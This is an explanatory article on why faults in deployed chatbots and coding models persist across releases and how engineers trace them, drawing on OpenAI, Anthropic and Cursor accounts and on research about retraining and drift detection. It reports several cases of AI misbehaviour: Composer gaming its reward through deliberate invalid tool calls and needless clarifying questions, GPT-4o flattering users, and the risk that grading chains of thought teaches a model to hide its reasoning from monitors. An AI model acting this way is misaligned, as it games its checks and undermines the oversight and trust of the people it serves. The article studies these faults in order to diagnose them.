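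In practice, *L* depends on what has to be repaired. A company can change a prompt within hours, but a fault caused by decisions made at the start of development takes far longer to remove. If *L* is 540 days, the low end of Anthropic's estimate, and the company releases a version every 45 days, the first version to benefit is the 15th, after 675 days.

The release interval can also affect *F*. When versions change quickly, complaints about several of them arrive together, which can slow diagnosis. But a succession of versions can also make a fault easier to notice. OpenAI did not pursue the goblins very far after GPT-5.1, and the bigger increase in GPT-5.4 led staff to the cause. If the company had kept GPT-5.1 for six months, the habit would have annoyed fewer people, but it might have stayed too rare for anyone to investigate.

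Longer use does little to reveal some training errors. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded models' chains of thought in some reinforcement learning runs. It tries to avoid this because a model could learn to write reasoning that earns a good grade but hides what it is doing. The error affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, two smaller models, and Instant models from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Users could not have recognised this error from the models' answers, so OpenAI had to find it by checking its own training.

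### How one version helps to train the next

Faults can also persist because developers train new versions on material that older ones produced. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style, some high-scoring answers contain a particular tic, and the model then produces the tic more often during training. When staff reuse those answers as fine-tuning examples, the model becomes even more likely to produce it.

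A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Staff also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. So even filtering for single words required some judgement. Flattery and false confidence have no distinctive vocabulary, so they would be much harder to filter out.

Users' reactions are another source of training data. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as a reward in training the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, learns much faster from what people do with its models' work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of its coding model, Composer, and converts their responses into rewards. Cursor then updates the weights, tests the new checkpoint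 and releases it if it finds no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours.

Releasing checkpoints quickly helps keep the training data "on-policy", meaning that the data comes from the same model that is being trained. If it came from an older checkpoint, the rewards would apply to choices that the current model might no longer make. Jackson and colleagues say this would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the method increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. For Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

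Composer also learned to exploit errors in its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Staff saw the share of edits falling and changed the reward.

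Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This is plausible for a broken tool request, which a programmer can see, but less convincing for flattery, which users rewarded in GPT-4o. Cursor also caught the second problem because it was already tracking how often Composer edited code, whereas OpenAI did not count mentions of goblins until a researcher suggested it.

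Fast training cannot make up for slow diagnosis. If *T* and *L* in the timing model are both five hours but *F* is still 120 days, the repair arrives after about 120 days instead of 180, yet it first appears in the 577th checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours.

Old conversations can also influence versions released years later. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* let people with consumer accounts choose whether the company could use their chats and coding sessions to train future models. If they agree, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. It also keeps feedback on Claude's answers for five years, but it does not train future models on conversations that people have deleted. The policy does not cover business accounts or the API. If a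 company released a version every 50 days, five years would span 36 releases. Chats include the model's replies, so without careful filtering, a new version could pick up habits from one retired years earlier.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical theory of models that influence their own future training data. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

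In their notation, θ stands for a model's weights and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results when somebody deploys the model. The loss, ℓ(*z*; θ), measures how badly the model does on one piece of data, *z*. Repeated retraining means deploying a model, collecting the resulting data, finding the weights with the lowest average loss on those data, and deploying the new model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

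If retraining returns the same weights, the model is "performatively stable". Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the weights change by a given amount. The loss must also be strongly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and γ is the bowl's minimum upward curvature. The loss must be smooth as well, and β limits how quickly its slope can change as the weights or the data change.

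The condition works because each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, the distance to the stable model at least halves each round, so after four rounds it is at most a sixteenth of what it was. If the factor is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least ½ and 1 otherwise. If the model predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so retraining changes the prediction to 0. The outcome then becomes 1, retraining changes the prediction back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

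Large language models do not meet these conditions. The loss is not strongly convex in the weights, because swapping two neurons along with their connections gives different weights that produce the same answers. The loss would then have at least two equally low points, which a strongly convex function cannot have. Nobody has shown that ε is small enough for a chatbot either, and a modest update can change a model's manner enough to change what people say to it.

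The theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data, but ChatGPT's users change their habits and ask about new events even when the model stays the same. Developers also change the rewards, the examples and sometimes the pretrained base, rather than just solving the same training problem again on newer data.

The theorem gives no guarantee without these assumptions, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, but retraining may still work. Some later work relaxes the assumptions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on a model's predictions instead of its weights, which avoids the problem of swapped neurons. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that retraining on data from several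 earlier models, not just the latest, converges for a broader class of problems. This may be a reason to keep old data, though their result does not cover the full training of a chatbot.

A model that retraining no longer changes may still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible model, as measured by its loss on the data that results from deploying it. So a developer cannot conclude that users are well served just because successive versions have stopped changing in some respect.

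### Do inherited habits fade?

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) is the work closest to the goblin problem. Hardt considers a language model that is repeatedly trained on a mixture of fresh, high-quality data and text from its predecessor. Each round multiplies any inherited distortion by the share of the data that comes from the predecessor. If half of the data are fresh and a word appears 100 times too often, the next version uses it 50 times too often, the one after that 25 times, and so on. If all of the data come from the predecessor, the distortion stays the same.

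The distortion shrinks much more slowly if the company keeps all the old model-written text in its training data. When each round adds equal amounts of fresh and model-written data to a growing pool, the distortion eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds. Reducing it to a tenth then takes roughly 100 times as many rounds in total. If the company instead discards the old data and uses a new half-and-half mixture each round, the same reduction takes four rounds from the start.

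Hardt's calculation assumes that each model reproduces its training data perfectly and that nothing else favours the distortion, but in the goblin case a reward did favour it. Suppose the reward multiplies the excess use of a word by *k* in each version, so that the full multiplier is *k* × λ. If λ is 0.5 and *k* is 3, the excess grows by half with each version, even though half of the data are fresh. If the company removes the reward, *k* falls to 1 and the excess halves with each version, so it takes four versions to fall below a tenth of its earlier level. Also filtering out the old examples, as OpenAI did, should make the excess shrink faster.

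## How can a problem be traced to the change that caused it?

OpenAI staff had to trace the goblin habit to the reward that favoured it before they could remove that reward, and they had a distinctive word to count. Most regressions have no such marker, and several changes often reach users during the same weeks. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods in which people complained that Claude had got worse. Engineers eventually found three separate causes in each period, none of which was a change to a model's weights.

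### Three infrastructure faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips designed by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The same weights therefore run on several inference stacks, and a fault in one stack affects only some users.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error on 5 August began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the way it spreads requests across servers, and many more ordinary requests went to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

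By then Anthropic had introduced two more faults, both on Google's chips. A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might contain Thai characters. At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each token. The rewrite exposed an existing bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and this bug sometimes excluded the most probable token.

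| Fault | Began | Models affected | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 Aug | Sonnet 4 | Fix began 4 Sept and reached all of Anthropic's own services by 16 Sept |
| Nonsensical tokens | 25 Aug | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 28 Aug for Opus, 2 Sept for Sonnet |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 Aug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 Sept for Haiku, 12 Sept for Opus 3 |

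The faults affected users differently, so people who compared their experiences contradicted each other, and the reports looked to Anthropic like random, inconsistent decline. Someone using Sonnet 4 in the last week of August could have encountered all three faults, while someone using Opus 4.1 could have encountered only the nonsensical tokens, and only for three days. The routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a person's request, it usually answered the follow-ups too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and some had many. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

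A developer can find a real cause without explaining all the complaints, as Anthropic did at first. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice in which the company blamed an update to its inference stack for 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1, ending on 28 August. The dates match those of the nonsensical tokens. But by then the routing error had lasted three weeks, and Anthropic did not start to fix it for another week.

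Before deploying a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, checked some answers by hand and tried the change on a small group. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could produce a bad token and still finish the task. The tests were also noisy. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

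Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users have not sent in as feedback, so engineers could not freely examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service, where a routing error would show up. It had also developed tests that better distinguished a working inference stack from a broken one, and had added a check for unexpected characters.

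### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The next set of faults came from the harness, settings and system prompt of Claude Code and two related products. Developers who called the models directly through the API did not have these problems, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, Claude Code was only slightly less intelligent at medium effort and much faster. Users could switch back, and a notice in the product explained the change, but most people kept the default and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

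A fault in the harness began on 26 March. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, giving the model a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. A bug made the harness clear it again on every later turn. Claude gradually lost the record of its reasons as it worked, and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some people reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

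On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no regression in several weeks of internal testing. Staff later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. In one test, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

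InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. In early April, a user who often returned to old sessions could have experienced both lower effort and missing reasoning. A user who had chosen high effort and worked in short sessions might have noticed nothing until 16 April. That user could easily have blamed the weights of Opus 4.7, because Claude Code users had never had the new model without the new instruction.

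Staff did not notice the reasoning bug quickly, partly because many of them were using a build meant for testing new features. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One changed how messages queued on Anthropic's servers and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried public builds. The faulty code had also passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that ran without a break would not have triggered it. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

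The 3% drop was hard to find for a different reason, which is that chance alone could produce a drop that size. Suppose a model passes 70% of tasks and a new instruction lowers this to 67%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, two runs typically differ by about three points by chance. Staff would need about 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, though they could use fewer if they compared the versions task by task. Running a broad set of tests also makes it more likely that at least one will show a bad result by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which is stronger evidence against the instruction than a drop in one would be.

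Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public build, and that it would test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model. It also said that any change that might reduce intelligence would get a longer trial and a gradual release. When staff later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code changes and the related code, the model found the reasoning bug, which Opus 4.6 missed. This use of AI review is promising, but the staff already knew which changes to show the model, and Anthropic did not say how many false alarms the method would raise.

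### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in a guide to running large online services, describes judging a release by comparing measurements from before and after it as risky, because time is one of the biggest sources of change in what engineers measure. After a Monday release, for example, they may be comparing a weekend with a working day.

Williams and colleagues found the same difficulty in their study of ChatGPT. They measured how much the rate of each fault varied from week to week while one version was in use, and compared this with the change from one version to the next. The median variation within a version was larger than the median change between neighbouring versions. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between versions were larger.

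If a typical fault becomes somewhat more common after a release, the rise may be no larger than the ordinary variation within a single version. A very large rise is better evidence that the release caused it, but the developer still has to rule out anything else that changed in the same week.

Users' changing habits may not cause most of the variation. Williams and colleagues point out that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each version was in use. For example, it cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026, in the middle of the period from which the study drew that model's conversations. Chance probably contributes too. The study included an average of roughly 27,000 GPT-5.2 conversations a week over seven weeks. A fault that occurs five times in 100,000 replies would appear about once a week in such a sample, so its measured rate could double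 or fall to zero without any real change.

### Recording what produced each answer

Engineers can narrow the search for the cause if they know exactly what produced each answer. For a chatbot, a complete record would include the checkpoint, system prompt, harness version, thinking setting, inference-stack build, type of chip, group of servers and any experiments that applied to the user.

Google gives an example of why it helps to track error rates separately for each version. If 5% of traffic goes to a new version that fails on 20% of requests, the service's overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which may look like ordinary variation. A chart with a separate line for each version shows the new version's 20% error rate immediately.

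OpenAI improved its records in October 2025, after users complained that Codex had become worse around the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team began linking each piece of feedback to the hardware that had handled the conversation. Staff were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also trained statistical models to find which software versions, operating systems, types of hardware and other factors were associated with users leaving. Some older machines performed slightly worse in both this analysis and direct tests, and OpenAI stopped using them.

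The team found several other small problems. One bug, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. Codex also became less accurate after condensing a long session several times, and such sessions had become more common. The team found no single large fault that explained the complaints. Users had also connected Codex to more outside tools over time, so some of the decline they noticed may have come from their own setups.

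Keeping such records takes few resources compared with running the model, and engineers can count faults by chip or prompt version without reading every conversation. But the records show only correlations. If older machines mostly serve one region or one type of customer, those users' requests may explain a difference in fault rates. Tracking many measurements also produces false alarms. Meta monitors about 800,000 measurements for regressions caused by changes to its code or settings, according to *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* (2026). If each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, staff would get about 800 false alarms a day.

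### Comparing versions at the same time

An A/B test avoids the weakness of before-and-after comparisons, but the company has to run two versions at once, and some people get the worse one. The test also assumes that neither group affects the other. Google warns that the two versions may share servers or data, so a bad new version can also make the old one worse. The difference between them would then look small even though everyone was getting worse service, so engineers should also check each version against a fixed standard.

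After the release, a holdback group can continue the comparison. Suppose, as an illustration, that complaints on a new version rise from 20 to 32 per 100,000 messages. In a randomly chosen holdback group, which still has the old version, they rise from 20 to 28 over the same period. The effect of the version is the difference between the two increases:

(32 − 20) − (28 − 20) = 12 − 8 = 4

The new version accounts for four of the 12 extra complaints. The other eight would have occurred anyway, perhaps because of a server fault or a change in what people were asking. With only a before-and-after comparison, developers would have attributed all 12 to the new version.

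Statisticians call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the release, complaints would have risen equally in both groups. Random assignment makes this reasonable, but it would be much less safe to assume if people had chosen whether to update, since those who update early may use the product differently. Even with random assignment, people who notice that they have a new version may complain more readily than people who don't.

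Because the groups in this example were random and started at the same rate, the company could also compare 32 with 28 directly. This gives the same answer with less random error, since it does not depend on the two earlier measurements. If the holdback group sends 100,000 messages a day, 1% of the imaginary service's traffic, the company would need about two weeks to collect enough messages for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need longer if each person's messages resembled one another.

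The holdback group measures the effect of the whole release. If the release contained new weights, a new prompt and a new harness, the company still does not know which of them caused the four complaints. It also has to explain the other eight, which may come from a fault in a component both groups share.

### Running old versions again

Engineers can send the same requests to an old snapshot and a new one, so that changes in what people ask don't affect the comparison. They can do this after complaints arrive, without exposing anyone to a bad answer. Tibo's colleagues reran tests on every release of the Codex command-line program from version 0.40 onwards and on two months of changes to its prompts. They concluded that the prompt changes had not contributed to a regression. They also confirmed that version 0.45 was an improvement, because it did equally well in several tests while using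 about 10% fewer tokens.

Rerunning tests can find only problems that the tests measure. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes tracing a regression to a security change in version 0.43, which OpenAI had released on 1 October. The team had tested that version and missed the problem. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published its investigation.

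The conditions of the rerun also matter. *From Code Changes to Slowdowns* summarises research which found that the same speed test can give results more than 100% apart because cloud computers vary so much. Engineers could still detect slowdowns of 10% or less if they ran both versions on the same machines in random order. The same precaution makes sense for AI models, since OpenAI and Anthropic both found faults that depended on hardware.

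For each old snapshot, the company has to keep the matching prompt, harness and inference stack as well as the weights. Otherwise, the comparison includes the effects of newer software. A replay can also show the opposite change from real use. In the replays by Williams and colleagues, disallowed sexual content fell from 56.2 to 37.8 cases per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but in real use it rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Staff who relied on the replay alone would have ruled out the new model as a cause of the rise, though it may have contributed.

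### Removing one change at a time

Anthropic found the harmful brevity instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and repeating the tests, a method called ablation. For a release with five changes, engineers need six sets of tests: one with all the changes and five that each leave out a different one. This is practical for lines in a prompt but far more expensive for changes to training, because removing one may mean training the model again. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, so testing them separately had not been enough.

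The difficulty is that changes can interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether another is present. Anthropic said the brevity instruction did its damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. A made-up example shows how this complicates the results:

| Instructions in the prompt | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 80% |
| A only | 79% |
| B only | 79% |
| Both A and B | 74% |

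Staff who tested each instruction alone would expect the score to fall by about two points with both, but it falls by six. Removing either A or B then raises the score by five points, so it makes little sense to divide the six-point loss between them. The company can still recover most of the loss by removing either one. In a worse case, either instruction alone could cause the entire loss. Removing only one would then have no effect, so both would look harmless.

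Engineers would have to test every combination of changes to rule out every interaction. Each change can be present or absent, so five changes make 32 combinations, and ten make 1,024. A company with enough users can test all 32 at once by switching each change on or off at random for each person. Half the users have any given change, so everybody's data helps measure its average effect. But only about 3% of users have any particular combination, which makes an unusual interaction hard to detect.

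Evidence from ordinary software suggests that changes tested at the same time rarely interact. Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023) examined every pair of A/B tests running on a single day in each of four products. It found no interactions in three of the products, and in the fourth it found them in about one in 50,000 combinations of a pair of tests and a measurement. No change in those cases clearly helped one group and clearly harmed another, although weak interactions could have escaped detection. Microsoft therefore usually lets tests overlap, because giving each test its own users would leave too few people in each.

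But Microsoft also describes an exception in which one test turns an advertisement's text red and another turns its background red, so people who get both cannot read it. Spotify, which runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, says interactions become more likely when experiments change the same part of a product. A model's weights, system prompt and thinking time all affect the same answer, so developers should expect more interactions than Microsoft found among its tests.

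Feature flags are switches that turn parts of a program on or off without a new release. They make it easy to undo a change, but each one multiplies the possible combinations of settings. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so engineers can test almost none of them. Tibo's team removed more than 60 flags while investigating Codex and planned to remove another 80.

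### Searching through an ordered list

If engineers have a list of changes in the order they were made, they can find the one that caused a fault by binary search, which programmers call bisection. They start with an old build that works and a new one that doesn't, and test the one halfway between. The result shows which half of the list contains the faulty change, and they repeat the process on that half. Each test halves the number of possible causes, so a list of *n* changes takes about log₂ *n* tests.

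Binary search makes even very long lists of changes manageable. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. A binary search through 2,500 changes takes 12 tests, and one through 30,000 takes 15.

Engineers can often find the cause of a problem in fewer tests if they start with recent changes. Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) studied 8,172 bug reports from three large software projects in *BISCEPTER* and found that half of the bugs came from the latest 0.69% of changes. When they used each project's history to choose which builds to test, they needed about 26% fewer tests on average.

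Binary search relies on the fault appearing once and then staying, which Anthropic's faults in 2026 did not do. Suppose engineers had known that Claude Code worked well on 3 March and badly on 18 April, and searched between those dates. At the halfway point, 26 March, the default effort was already too low, so they would have ruled out everything later and ended at the change of 4 March. That change did harm users, but Anthropic had reversed it by 18 April, when the brevity instruction was causing the trouble. To avoid this, engineers need a separate test for each symptom, such as forgetting earlier decisions, instead of a general judgement of quality.

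The search also leads to the change that made a fault visible, which may not be the change that contains the defect. In 2025, complaints jumped after Anthropic changed its load balancing, but the routing error was already more than three weeks old. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the compiler bug until the August rewrite removed it. Undoing either recent change would have helped users but left the defect in place.

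Random behaviour also makes the cause harder to find, because tests sometimes fail even when the code is sound. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues at Google report in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (2023) that repeating every test steadily increases the computation needed, while accuracy stops improving. Their method gives each change a probability of being the cause, updates the probabilities after every test and uses them to choose the next test. It assumes that a test can fail by accident but not pass by accident. This is often untrue of language models, because a faulty version still gives a good answer most of the time.

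Suppose a fault appears in 10% of answers from faulty versions and never in answers from good ones. Testing one answer from a faulty version would miss the fault 90% of the time. Testing 29 answers would miss it about 5% of the time, but a search that tests seven faulty versions would still have a 29% chance of missing it at least once. To bring that chance down to 5%, engineers would need 47 answers at each step, or 705 for a 15-step search. This is still practical, but a fault that appears once in 100,000 answers would need thousands of times as many. V8's *Flake bisect*, a guide for people who work on the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, lists one-in-a-million faults among those its automatic search cannot handle. The search also stops if the older builds are no longer available.

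Binary search is better suited to tracing problems in code than in model weights. A developer can test checkpoints from one training run to find roughly when a behavior appeared, but this does not separate the effects of the data, rewards and settings that the run used throughout.

### Do shorter release intervals make tracing easier?

When releases are more frequent, each contains fewer changes that could have caused a problem, but there is less time to compare a version with its predecessor before the next release. The table uses a hypothetical company that makes two changes a day and keeps a holdback group that sends 100,000 messages a day.

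| Days between releases | Changes per release | Tests to remove each change once | Tests for a binary search | Messages from the holdback group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 500,000 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 6 | 2.5 million |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 5 million |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 8 | 10 million |

A shorter interval between releases greatly reduces the work of removing changes one at a time, and reduces the number of possible combinations of changes even more, but it barely affects a binary search. However, the comparison of 32 complaints with 28 needed about 1.4 million messages from the holdback group, so a company that releases every five days could not complete it before the next version. The company could keep the same people on the old version for longer, but it would then be measuring the combined effect of several releases.

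Google gives similar advice for ordinary services. It recommends small releases because they are easier to undo, but advises engineers to test only one at a time on live traffic, since overlapping tests can contaminate each other's results. A team that releases every day therefore cannot test each release for a week. Short tests work for a fault that causes an immediate error message, but they work less well for the reasoning bug in Claude Code, which appeared only when people returned to old sessions, or for any harm that develops over weeks.

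Short intervals between releases help only if the company makes fewer changes at once. If it changes a prompt on Monday, the harness on Wednesday and the weights on Friday, each release is small, but any of the three could have caused a complaint the following week. Frequent small releases can therefore be as hard to diagnose as one large release, but engineers can still separate the changes if they keep a complete record and delay some of them for a random group of users.

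The Claude Code team now relies heavily on the ability to undo changes. According to Wang, the team puts a change behind a flag, lets employees use it first, and then releases it to people on the "latest" version before those on the "stable" one. From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This suggests that a team can make many more changes without losing control of them, though the total number of reversals may still have risen. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share reversed had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes than before. The figures also count only faults that somebody noticed and traced to a particular change.

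## Can people outside the company tell when a model has changed?

When engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI traced faults in their systems, they could read logs, rerun old code and see which server had handled a request. People outside the company have only the model's answers, its name and the company's announcements.

Researchers who describe a model's behaviour and people who report harmful answers need to know which version they used. Businesses build software that relies on a model behaving in a certain way. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that people notice a drop in quality when talking to a model, but in automated work they may not notice it until three tasks later.

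A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### The GPT-4 study of 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, according to a summary in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026).

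Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this test measured the format of the replies rather than the model's ability. The June version often put Markdown marks around its code, which make the code easier to read in a chat window but cause it to fail if a program runs the whole reply unedited. An automated system could have stopped working even if a programmer who copied only the code might have noticed no decline.

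*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that Chen, Zaharia and Zou's study compared explicitly different versions, although Chishti and colleagues describe the drop as happening without any version change. The study is therefore good evidence that successive versions can differ a lot, but not that a fixed snapshot changed. It also found that the same version gave different answers when asked again, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, so a few changed answers are not enough to show that a model has changed.

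### How log-probability tracking works

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to check whether an API still serves the same model. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. A log probability is the natural logarithm of that number, so 50% becomes about −0.69 and 1% about −4.61. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Most changes to a model's weights shift these values slightly, even when the model still gives the same answer.

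The figures also fluctuate when nobody has changed anything. Servers process several people's requests together, and both the other requests and the type of chip can slightly affect the arithmetic. The researchers therefore compare averages:

1. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. They do this several times, for example ten.
2. They repeat the same requests later.
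3. They average each token's log probability in each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they give it the lowest value on that list.
4. They take the difference between each token's two averages, ignore the sign, and average these differences over all the tokens. The result is *S*.
5. They pool all the replies, split them at random into two equal groups and calculate *S* again. After many random splits, the share that give a larger or equal *S* is the *p*-value.

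In a made-up example with two tokens, the averages move from −0.50 and −2.00 to −0.58 and −1.84. The differences are 0.08 and 0.16, so *S* is 0.12. If only three of 1,000 random splits give an *S* of at least 0.12, the *p*-value is 0.003, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Cost and sensitivity

To test the method, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small models whose weights anyone can download. They fine-tuned some copies, added random noise to others and deleted some of the weights in the rest. They then compared their method with two others. One measures changes in a model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, model equality testing, compares the wording of longer answers to 25 prompts.

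The accuracy figure in the table is the chance that a test gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year | Smallest share of weights whose deletion it reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | 1/1,024 or less |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 | 1/16 |
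| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 | 1/2 |

The new method was only slightly more accurate overall than the algebra questions, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its cost advantage is much clearer, since it costs less than a thousandth as much as either rival. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights. The largest of the five models had 8 billion parameters, so the sensitivity figures may not apply exactly to leading commercial models.

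### What hourly checks found

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. They identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models. Two changes appeared in both the free and paid versions of an endpoint and were counted twice, so there were probably only 35 separate changes.

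An open-weight model can change even though its published weights stay the same, because a company that hosts it can use different software or store the weights less precisely to save money. Customers may not know. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

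Open-weight models also made up most of the sample. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure service accounted for about a quarter of the tracking time and three of the changes. If all their endpoints were closed models, each closed endpoint changed about 0.3 times a year and each open-weight one about 1.1 times.

The researchers raised no alarms for OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but OpenAI may still have changed something. In the live checks, they compared each day's replies with the next day's and raised an alarm only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. This strict rule prevents false alarms, but it also misses many of the small changes that the method could detect in the laboratory.

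An alarm does not show whether the model got worse. In one case at a provider called Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, and the researchers think the cause was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new chips, new software or a new system prompt. A customer can use an alarm to decide when to run slower tests that measure quality.

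Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider could also recognise the one-letter request and send it to an unchanged model. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made the one-token test impossible there, though it still worked on OpenAI's own API.

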